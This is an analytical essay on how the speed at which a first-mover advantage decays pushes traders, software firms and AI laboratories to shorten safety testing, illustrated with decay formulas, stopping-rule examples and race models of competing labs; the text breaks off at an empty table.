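# How the half-life of a competitive advantage determines whether safety checks survive

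## What the half-life of an advantage is, and which safety checks it threatens

The half-life of a competitive advantage is the time it takes for the value of being ahead of rivals to fall by half. Traders, software engineers and AI developers often have to finish a test or review before they act, and their advantage shrinks while they do it. A shorter half-life may lead them to cut these checks short or skip them.

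Some of the shortest-lived advantages are in electronic markets. A price change in one place leaves related prices elsewhere briefly out of date, and trading firms race to buy or sell at an old price before the firm offering it withdraws it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) timed such races on the London Stock Exchange, using nine weeks of messages from 2015. The most common winning margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the average race was worth about £2. A firm that reacts a millisecond late will usually miss the chance to trade at the old price.

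The AI company Anthropic had a longer-lasting advantage. It first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks were ready. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A few months is roughly ten billion times as long as a millisecond, but in both cases any time spent on checks uses up part of the advantage.

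### First-mover value and how it decays

First-mover value is how much more an actor gains by acting before its rivals than by acting at the same time or later. Suppose a company would earn $10 million by releasing a product at the same time as everyone else and $18 million by releasing it first. Its first-mover value is $8 million, because it would earn the other $10 million without being first.

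If that value decays at a steady proportional rate, what remains after a time t is

V(t) = V × 2^(−t/h)

where V is the first-mover value at the start and h is the half-life. In words: each time another half-life passes, half of what was left disappears. With $8 million at stake and a half-life of 30 days, $4 million remains after 30 days, $2 million after 60 and $1 million after 90. A 30-day test therefore has a cost of waiting (the first-mover value lost while a check runs) of $4 million.

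Real advantages seldom decay this smoothly. An out-of-date price keeps its full value until somebody trades on it, and then it is worth nothing. An AI company's lead may hold for weeks and then collapse on the day a rival releases a better model. In such cases, the half-life is best understood as the time by which half of the expected value, averaged over many opportunities, is gone.

The half-life of an advantage is different from the size of the lead, which is the distance to the nearest rival. An inventor who files a patent one day before a competitor has a tiny lead but an advantage that may last for decades. Management scholars study the lead directly. *Entry Timing Advantages*, a survey of their work, describes a shift in focus from the very "first mover" to order of entry and "lead time". Amodei's public calculations are also about leads. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next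 model (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called this a large sacrifice because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but losing it need not halve the lead's value, which depends on how quickly customers commit and how easily they can switch later.

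There is good evidence that the total prize for being first can stay the same while the half-life shrinks. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises a study by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim of two securities that track the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract and a fund. When their prices drifted apart, a fast trader could buy one and sell the other at a profit. The median life of such an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, yet its profitability stayed constant. Faster machines changed who could win, but not the total winnings. This is a fixed prize, meaning that the total value of being first does not depend on how fast the advantage decays. A company that earns a set amount for every day it stays ahead has a fixed flow instead, so a shorter half-life reduces its total. Small prizes per race can also add up to a large total. Aquilina and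 colleagues counted 537 races a day in the average stock of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, and estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

Delay also reduces the value of future payments through ordinary discounting, the preference for money now over money later, even without rivals. At 5 percent a year, a payment loses half its present value in about fourteen years, and a 30-day test reduces it by about 0.4 percent. In the example above, the same test eliminated half of the first-mover value. If a rule makes every competitor wait the same 30 days, whoever was ahead stays ahead, but they all still lose about 0.4 percent to discounting.

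### How common first-mover advantages are

All of this assumes that being first is worth something, which management researchers have debated for nearly forty years. According to *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, wait until uncertainty about the technology and the market is resolved, enter through a new technology when one appears, and exploit the incumbent's slowness to adapt.

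Later studies were less favorable to first movers, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and dropped out of researchers' samples, so followers were mistaken for pioneers. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first lowered long-run profits on average. A 2016 study of European mobile operators found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman himself now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

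*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook chapter by the same two authors, observes that competitors seemed to be imitating and substituting faster than in an earlier era. That would mean shorter half-lives, but the chapter also shows that researchers use the term "first mover" loosely, which makes any such trend hard to measure.

This literature is mostly about whether an advantage lasts for years. A safety check needs protection only while it runs, which is a much shorter period, and a pioneer that will eventually lose its market can still be in a great hurry during that time. Whether the check survives then depends on what the people deciding believe they stand to lose. If they are wrong, they may cut the safety check needlessly.

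### Checks, monitoring and erosion

A check is a verification step completed before an action takes effect, such as a test, a review, a risk limit or an outside evaluation. Monitoring happens afterwards, as when an exchange reviews the day's trades in the evening or an AI company watches for misuse of a model it has released. Monitoring costs money but doesn't delay the action, so it uses up none of the advantage of moving first, and a short half-life gives an organisation little direct reason to cut it. A short half-life may even favour monitoring, because a hurried organisation can promise to watch closely afterwards instead of testing beforehand, though this is a poor substitute when the harm can't be undone.

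A delay protects people only to the extent that somebody uses the time to find and fix faults, so it is not a safety check by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that people always objected to early proposals for slowing AI by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was sound in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he now believes researchers could use the time well.

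Erosion means shortening or skipping a check so that it falls below the level a decision-maker would choose after counting the harm to everyone. Companies do not normally count all of that harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the customers in the car. Economists expect a company to invest too little in preventing harm to outsiders when that harm brings it no matching cost through fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

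A safety check can get shorter without eroding. An engineer who automates a three-day test and catches the same faults in three hours has lost nothing. Some checks were too long to begin with, because the last week of testing rarely found anything. Delay can also hurt other people. A hospital that spends a month testing a security update leaves its patients' records exposed for that month. Measuring how long a check took is easy, but identifying erosion also requires an estimate of how long the check should have taken.

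### Four settings

Four kinds of competition put the idea to work. The time scales here are rough.

| Setting | Who competes | For what | Which check delays them | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | Trading firms | Prices that others have not yet updated | The pre-trade risk check, an automatic test of an order against limits before it reaches an exchange | Nanoseconds to milliseconds |
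| Cyber defence | Defenders against attackers | Systems with a known flaw | Testing a software update before installing it | Hours to weeks |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Finders of a flaw against others who may find it too | Knowledge of the flaw while it is still secret | The disclosure window, in which the vendor prepares a fix before the finder publishes | Days to months |
| AI laboratories | Companies building the most capable models | Customers, staff and a lead in research | Safety testing and outside evaluation before release | Weeks to months |

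The trading row includes nanoseconds (billionths of a second) because firms now compete for advantages that small. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* describes a dispute at the derivatives exchange Eurex over a trick in which a machine starts sending an order before it receives the market data that will trigger it. Laboratory tests by Mosaic, a party to the dispute, suggested that the trick gains up to 6.4 nanoseconds and gives a fourfold increase in the chance of being first.

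Competing companies might agree to wait for one another, but in cyber defence the rival is an attacker who gains from every hour the defender spends testing. Skipping the tests is also dangerous. Operators blamed some of a run of incidents in November 2026 on patching so rushed that it crashed the system, an explanation that Mowshowitz (2026) repeats with evident irony in *AI #195*.

### The argument in four premises

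The case for expecting people to cut their checks rests on four claims:

1. The value of acting first decays while the check runs.
2. The value lost exceeds what the check saves the person deciding.
3. That person can shorten or skip the check.
4. Rivals will not wait.

When all four premises hold, whoever decides does better by cutting the check, and rivals in the same position are tempted to do the same. The half-life affects the first premise. For the same prize and check, a shorter half-life means a larger loss, which makes the second premise more likely to hold, though this may not follow if the prize shrinks too. The argument predicts only that people will be tempted to cut the check, not that they will do it. Whether cutting it counts as erosion depends on who would bear the harm.

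The first premise fails if being first has little value. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be true of AI, in which case companies have less reason to race, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They add that a race does not need a finish line, since companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. The pressure is greatest when the gap between companies is small, and a front-runner with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

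The second premise depends on the words "the person deciding". A check saves a company the lawsuits, regulation and loss of reputation that follow an accident, and these can be strong reasons to keep it. These reasons are weaker when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, which Askell and colleagues expect to be common with complex AI systems. At a trading firm, by contrast, a misplaced digit in an order can lose the firm its own money within seconds.

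Whether the third premise holds depends on who controls the check. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back and could have reversed that decision. A trader whose orders pass through someone else's risk check cannot choose to skip it, however short the half-life.

The fourth premise partly explains the first, since an advantage decays largely because rivals keep moving. It is a separate premise because an agreement or a common rule could change it without slowing anyone's technology. AI industry insiders assert it openly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

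Some companies do wait even when their competitors don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead, and argues that good practice spreads because recruits favour the companies known for it. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the size of the sacrifice is his own estimate. Still, a four-month hold on a leading model is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides caution.

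The same essay also suggests a limit to what one company will do alone. Amodei proposes that the law should bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment and a "first small step". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds 14 days wholly inadequate. He attributes the difference between the two periods to Amodei's unwillingness to wait longer without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same, and argues that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should take any delay it can get, unconditionally. An experiment may start small for other reasons, so the gap of 46 to 76 days is at best a crude measure of how much delay Amodei thinks Anthropic can accept while its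 rivals keep moving.

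## When faster decay raises the cost of waiting, and when it lowers it

Anyone considering dropping a safety check has to compare the cost of waiting with what the check saves. Short formulas for both amounts show that faster decay raises the cost of waiting in some cases and lowers it in others. The worked examples use invented sums and are not estimates for any real company.

### The price of a 30-day check

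The cost of waiting for a check that lasts d days follows from the decay formula, with V the first-mover value at the start and h the half-life:

cost of waiting = V × (1 − 2^(−d/h))

If a first-mover advantage is worth $100 million and has a half-life of 365 days, a 30-day check uses up about $5.5 million of it. The loss rises to $21 million with a half-life of 90 days, $50 million with 30 days and $95 million with 7 days. It can never exceed $100 million, the full value of the advantage.

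On the other side is the loss that the check prevents. A decider who counts only their own gains and losses will keep the check if

(chance of a fault) × (share caught) × (loss to the decider) > cost of waiting + direct cost

The direct cost covers testers, machines and materials. Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault, the check catches 60 percent of such faults, and a missed fault would cost the company $500 million. On average the check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 million, or $15 million. If the direct cost is negligible, the company keeps the check at a half-life of a year and skips it at 90 days. The check breaks even at a half-life of about 128 days. A direct cost of $3 million would raise the break-even half-life to about 163 days.

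The reward for haste is different at a half-life of 100 days than at 200, but the product is just as dangerous and the check works just as well. At any half-life, the company would keep a check that saved it more than $100 million after direct costs.

### When the prize shrinks too

That example has a fixed prize, as in the high-speed trading races where total profits stayed constant while opportunities got shorter. Now suppose instead that leading earns $1 million a day, and that the chance of still being ahead falls by half with every half-life. The expected total is then h/ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693, and the cost of waiting becomes

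(h/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−d/h))

| Half-life | Share of the prize lost in 30 days | Cost with a fixed prize of $100 million | Total prize with a fixed flow of $1 million a day | Cost with the fixed flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 5.5% | $5.5 million | $527 million | $29 million |
| 90 days | 21% | $21 million | $130 million | $27 million |
| 30 days | 50% | $50 million | $43 million | $22 million |
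| 7 days | 95% | $95 million | $10 million | $10 million |

With the fixed flow, the company skips the $15 million check when its lead decays slowly and runs the check once the half-life drops below about 13 days. With the fixed prize, it did the opposite.

A delay loses the same share of the total in both cases, but the totals differ. In the fixed-flow case, a month's delay costs at most a month's earnings, and if the lead would soon have vanished anyway, most of that month would have earned nothing. With a fixed prize, the same $100 million has to be earned in less time as the half-life shrinks. The prize at first loses $0.19 million a day when the half-life is a year, and $9.9 million a day when it is a week. The prize stays the same under faster decay only if the daily value of leading doubles every time the half-life halves.

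Many markets probably lie in between. Suppose each halving of the half-life cuts the prize by about 30 percent, starting from $100 million at 365 days. The 30-day check then costs $5.5 million, $10 million, $14 million and $13 million at the four half-lives in the table. The cost peaks at a half-life of about 17 days, so as an industry speeds up, the pressure on its checks could grow for years, then ease once the half-life falls below that point.

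Companies usually think of the cost of delay as an amount lost per unit of time. Mitchell (2017), in *Value of time/Cost of delay in R&D*, estimates it with a rule of thumb, the gross margin on the lost sales minus any new overheads. Delaying a product that would sell £10 million a year at a 50 percent margin costs about £100,000 a week, or less if an older product can stay on sale.

Drug development has better data than most fields. In *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025) used sales of 645 drugs and budgets for 447 trial protocols to estimate that a day's delay costs about $800,000 in lost sales and $40,000 in direct trial costs. The industry had long quoted $4 million to $5 million a day in lost sales, which came from dividing the yearly revenue of a typical 1990s blockbuster by 365. The journal version of the study, quoted in Healthcare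 Economist's *time is money* (2024), puts lost sales lower, at $500,000 a day. Even at that figure, and allowing for the fact that sales are not profits, waiting probably costs much more than testing. Smith and colleagues also found that average daily sales fell by $80,000 to $100,000 each year, so a day of testing now costs less in lost sales than it used to.

Other estimates treat the loss from delay as a share of total profit. *New Product Development* quotes an old McKinsey finding that companies lose 33 percent of after-tax profit when they ship a product six months late, but only 3.5 percent when they overspend on development by 50 percent. If steady decay caused the loss from shipping late, the profit would have a half-life of about ten months. This difference helps explain why managers might prefer an expensive check to a slow one.

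### An advantage that starts to decay only at release

If nothing erodes the advantage until the product is on sale, the half-life does not affect the cost of waiting. A 30-day check on a $100 million prize then costs only about $0.4 million, all from ordinary discounting, even if the advantage will have a half-life of a week once the product is on sale.

Patents show how much it matters when the period of advantage begins. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies almost always file before they begin human trials, because a rival might file first. The trials therefore use up part of the patent term. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years. The trial in patients with localized cancer took 18, because those patients live much longer.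 Ignoring any extension, a company that filed on the first day of the trial would have 17 years of protection left after the short trial and 2 after the long one. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

In their model, a long trial reduces the company's reward faster than the benefit to society if the patent clock starts at invention. Starting the clock when the drug reaches the market removes that distortion, unless companies are excessively impatient. Regulators require these trials, so companies can't skip them, but they can avoid drugs that need long ones. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays before drugs could reach the market. They can't say how much of this loss comes from patents and how much from corporate impatience.

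Some advantages can be lost in several ways. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long a company can keep outsiders from getting the capabilities of a dangerous AI model. Outsiders may build their own model, steal the company's, or distil it, which means training another model on its answers. Each route has its own rate, and independent rates add up. Rivals can keep building while the company tests its model, but they can't distil it without access. Suppose building and distillation contributed equally to a 30-day half-life. Only building would continue during testing, so the half-life would then be 60 days, and the 30-day check would cost $29 million of a $100 million prize instead of $50 million.

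### Choosing how long to test

A company rarely has to choose between a full 30-day check and none, because it can stop on any day. To find the best day, suppose testers find faults at a steady rate m, so that a share e^(−md) of the danger remains after d days (e is about 2.718). Let B be the loss the decider expects from releasing with no testing, and let k = ln 2/h, which expresses the half-life as a daily rate of decay. The decider wants the smallest total of

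B × e^(−md) + V × (1 − e^(−kd))

The first part is the loss from faults that remain, and the second is the cost of waiting. One more day of testing saves about mB × e^(−md) and loses about kV × e^(−kd). The decider should stop when these are equal, and solving for d gives

d* = ln(mB/kV) / (m − k)

This works when m is larger than k and mB is larger than kV. If mB is smaller than kV, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and the company releases at once.

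Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. Rinsaka and Dohi trace it to a model by Okumoto and Goel, in which engineers detect faults at an exponentially declining rate and choose the release date with the lowest expected cost. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) shows that in the extreme case, where testing or delay costs enough, the cheapest plan is not to test. Roy and Bagchi's *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (2004) is closer to the formula above. It weighs the costs of testing and of remaining faults against the opportunity cost of a late release.

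Suppose testers remove about a tenth of the remaining danger each day (m = 0.1), and being first is worth $100 million. Suppose also that releasing untested would, on average, cost the company $50 million and cost everyone, including the company, a total of $500 million.

| Half-life | Testing the company chooses (B = $50 million) | Danger remaining | Testing if it counted everyone's losses (B = $500 million) |
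|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 33 days | 4% | 57 days |
| 90 days | 20 days | 13% | 45 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 37% | 40 days |
| 14 days | 0.2 days | 98% | 46 days |

Erosion is the gap between how long the company tests and how long it would test if it counted everyone's losses. This gap grows from under 24 days at a half-life of a year to about 46 days at a half-life of two weeks. Not all of the fall in the company's testing is erosion, because a company that counted everyone's losses would also test for 17 fewer days at a half-life of 30 days than at a half-life of a year.

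As long as the company does some testing, the gap equals ln(10)/(m − k), where 10 is the ratio of everyone's losses to the company's own. The gap does not depend on V, so a larger prize shortens both tests by the same number of days. Faster decay widens the gap even if the company still bears a tenth of the harm.

Both columns count the whole $100 million as a loss when the company waits. Some of that money would go to a rival instead, which is not a loss to society, so the ideal test may be longer than the table suggests. But customers would benefit from an earlier release, which favors a shorter test.

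### Why very fast decay can lengthen a test

The last column falls to 40 days and then rises to 46. With a half-life of 30 days, about $40 million of first-mover value remains on day 40, and it is shrinking by $0.92 million a day. Another day of testing saves about the same amount, so testing should stop then. With a half-life of 14 days, most of the lead is gone by day 40. Only $14 million remains, and waiting another day loses $0.68 million of it. Testing for that day still saves $0.92 million, so it should continue.

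The company in the example stops testing before that point because it bears too little of the harm to wait through the expensive first weeks. At half-lives below about 14 days, it does no testing at all.

Roy and Bagchi instead assume that each further day a release is late causes a larger loss than the day before. That might suit a seasonal product or one with a contract deadline. Under their assumption, the pressure to release never eases, and there would be no late rise in testing. Very fast decay therefore eventually relieves the pressure only if the losses from delay level off.

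When k exceeds m, the advantage disappears faster than testers can remove the danger. In the example, this happens at half-lives below about 7 days. The formula then no longer gives the best day to stop. At a half-life of 5 days, it gives 26 days, which is the most expensive day the company could choose, because by then it has lost almost all of its lead and still carries some risk. The company does better either to release immediately or to give up the lead and test thoroughly. It releases immediately because its $50 million expected loss is smaller than the $100 million prize. If it counted the full $500 million, it would test until another day was no longer worth the testers' wages, which would take about 62 days at $100,000 a day.

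The pattern also reverses here when the flow is fixed. With $1 million a day at stake, kV is always $1 million, and the formula becomes ln(mB)/(m − k), with B in millions of dollars. As the half-life falls from a year to 90, 30 and 14 days, the company's testing lengthens from 16 days to 17, 21 and 32 days.

### Advantages that vanish in steps

These results assume steady decay, which describes some advantages fairly well. In *Trading with the Devil* (2025), researchers retrained a forecasting model every week on the latest 12 months of market data. The return the model could earn for a given amount of risk fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025.

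Other advantages grow before they shrink. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) reports that scientists' use of a language model typically rises to a peak and then falls, and that the time to the peak is 27 percent shorter for each later year of release. If most of the value arrives well after release, the first few days of delay may lose less of it than the formula implies.

Many advantages end suddenly. Budish and colleagues note that a branded drug's profits often change sharply when its patent expires. In AI, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds median gaps of about 2.6 to 4.8 months between leading labs' advances on benchmarks, so sudden changes in advantage there may come months apart.

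The formula can still work for steps if nobody knows when they will come. Commey assumes that outsiders have the same chance of obtaining an equivalent model at every moment, so the average over many leads decays exponentially. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year, implies a half-life of nearly nine months.

If a company is sure that its rival will launch in 40 days, and the prize goes to whoever launches first, it can run a 30-day safety check without losing any of the prize, but a 45-day check would lose all of it. The company is therefore under pressure to cut only the testing that would run past the deadline. An average half-life doesn't capture this cutoff, so using one could make it seem that the 30-day check would sacrifice part of the prize.

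### Faults that nobody has counted

The first example assumed a 5 percent chance of a fault. At 2 percent, the company would drop the check at half-lives below about 336 days, and at 10 percent, only below about 58 days. Two honest managers could disagree that much about the chance of a fault in a new product, and the one who wants to release it early has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

The assumption that testing finds faults at a steady rate is also doubtful. Brady, Anderson and Ball agree in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that the chance that a single fault escapes detection falls exponentially as testing continues. But in large systems the failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tests. Some faults show up easily and others hardly ever, so testers find the easy ones first and then make slow progress. Measurements of faults in IBM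 mainframe operating systems fit this pattern.

Suppose the danger that remains after d days is 10/(10 + d) of the original, so that it falls at the same rate as before at first, then more slowly. After 30 days, 25 percent of it is left instead of 5 percent. At a 30-day half-life, the company in the example stops testing just before day 6 instead of on day 10. If it counted everyone's losses, it would continue well past day 40, until the cost of the testing itself made it stop. Hard-to-find faults can therefore widen the gap between these two stopping points by making the first earlier and the second later.

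Scale makes rare failures matter more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators typically try hundreds to thousands of queries on a language model that will later process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a thousand test queries, but would occur about a thousand times in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that rare failures become near certainties with wide use.

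Statisticians have begun to offer stopping rules that do not require knowing the fault rate in advance. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) argues that older software models estimate the wrong quantity, the number of faults that remain, when they should estimate how likely a user is to encounter one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. This resembles estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist observes will belong to a new species.

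Their method gives an upper limit on that chance, which the developer can check after every test. The developer stops testing when the limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. Ordinary confidence limits are misleading here, because a developer who checks every day and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop because of luck. Li and colleagues' limit holds whenever the developer stops, with a chance of error fixed beforehand. This helps keep a hurried team from fooling itself, but the team still has to choose the threshold, and a short half-life is a reason to choose a loose one.

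### Who decides, and what the test is for

The formulas assume a single decision-maker with one view of costs. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus some share of the harm it causes. In the testing example that share is a tenth. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for a second distortion, in which a company may also capture a disproportionate part of the gains when a technology turns out well. This has an effect like raising V, so the company might still move too fast even if it were liable for all of the harm.

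They also distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects appear only with time, but others appear only when many people use the technology, and longer testing before release can't reveal those. Beyond some point, it may therefore be better to release the technology and keep looking for problems. In Roy and Bagchi's model, the cheapest plan is always to continue testing after release and patch any faults found. *Postrelease Testing And Software Release Policy For Enterprise-level Systems* finds that such a plan justifies an earlier release with more undetected faults but leads to fewer failures in use. A short test before release is therefore poor evidence that safety checks have eroded, at least for faults that a patch can repair before they do lasting damage.

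Sometimes the benefit of waiting decays as well. Commey considers giving selected defenders a dangerous AI model before the public, so that they can strengthen their systems. If defenders need two years on average and attackers will have an equivalent model in three months on average, the chance that a given defender finishes first within a one-year window is about 11 percent. Even an endless window would raise it only to 11.1 percent. As attackers get faster, the best window shrinks towards zero even for a decider who counts harm to everyone, so the shorter delay in this case is not a sign of erosion.

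Companies may test for too long. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model a software company that can patch its product after release. They find that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When there is a competitor, the company whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier and with more bugs than the monopolist would, and then spends more on patches.

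## What rivals and shared harm add to the pressure

The calculations so far treated the half-life as fixed, but it depends partly on how long rivals test. The company in the earlier example halved its testing when the half-life fell from 90 days to 30. If a rival shortens the half-life by cutting its tests, the company has a reason to cut too, and that puts more pressure on the rival. The point where such a sequence stops is called a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own.

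### Moving early because a rival might

Suppose two companies are testing similar products. A product's value rises in a straight line for 60 days as testers improve it, and a fully tested product with the whole market to itself would earn $100 million. Whoever releases first gets 60 percent of the market, and the other gets 40 percent. If both wait until day 60, they split the market and earn $50 million each.

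A company that released on day 59 would earn $59 million. Its rival, expecting this, would rather release on day 58 and earn $58 million than come second and earn $40 million. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day until day 40, when releasing first also earns $40 million. One company releases on day 40, the other finishes its 60 days of testing, and each earns $10 million less than if both had waited.

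This is preemption, in which each competitor moves earlier because the other might. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two companies the threat of preemption makes the leader's and the follower's profits equal. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, explain that the companies lose all the extra profit from leading because the leader enters much earlier than a monopolist would. If the market split 70–30 in the example, the first release would come around day 26. The first-mover advantage does not decay on its own here, so the rival's threat alone would cut the test by more than half.

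However, Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both companies adopting late is also an equilibrium. If a rival could respond to any release within hours, the first company would collect only a few hours of extra sales, too little to make up for selling a less-tested product. A very short half-life would then protect safety testing, unless those few hours decided which company customers stayed with for years.

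Companies in these models can see when a rival has moved, but scientists often don't know whether anyone else has had the same idea. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who make breakthroughs privately and choose how long to let them mature before disclosing them, which establishes priority. Waiting improves the work, but a rival may publish first. If the chance of that is 1 percent a day and the loser gets nothing, the idea has a half-life of about 69 days, and the researcher should publish once another day would add less than 1 percent to its value. The 1 percent depends on how long the rivals are willing to wait.

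In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein also consider how scientists choose what to work on. The projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors, so their model predicts that scientists will rush those projects most. If this is right, scientists do the least careful checking on the work that most deserves it.

Rivals can also make a company wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose between deploying an AI system now and testing it for another period. The first to deploy gets a larger market share, but its launch also reveals whether its system is safe, and the rival learns from this because the two systems are similar. When private testing is precise, the rival learns little from a launch, and the first-mover advantage can lead both companies to deploy too early. When private testing is imprecise,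 each may wait for the other to experiment on the public. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from premature deployment, to less deployment than would maximise the companies' joint profit, to no early deployment. For some values of the model's parameters, a company deploys early only because it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

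### A race decided by skipped precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and deciding how careful to be. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

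Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

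s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 67 percent with three teams and 80 percent with five. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and the more rivals it has, the less often it wins.

In this model, more information makes disaster more likely. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to win. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to complete safety, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

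Extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model does not represent the passage of time, so it cannot directly show the effect of a shorter half-life. Teams choose once, cannot respond to one another, and stop competing when the first AI arrives. But μ measures a closely related quantity, the size of the differences in capability relative to the head start a team can gain by skipping precautions. Skipping a week-long safety check will rarely change who wins if rivals are typically six months apart, but it often will if they are a week apart.

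### Three labs and a shared catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how fast to work during a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put a constant share of their computing power into making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Each lab's total computing power doubles every six months.

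A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins it 55 percent of the time.

Racing labs put half of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held every lab to the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

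The difference comes from how each lab values another month of delay. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 comes from ordinary discounting and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, but a lab deciding alone counts only its own. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough, because the labs count all three stakes and one of them wins the prize whatever the pace.

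Gan separates the two forces by removing one at a time:

| Case | Reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
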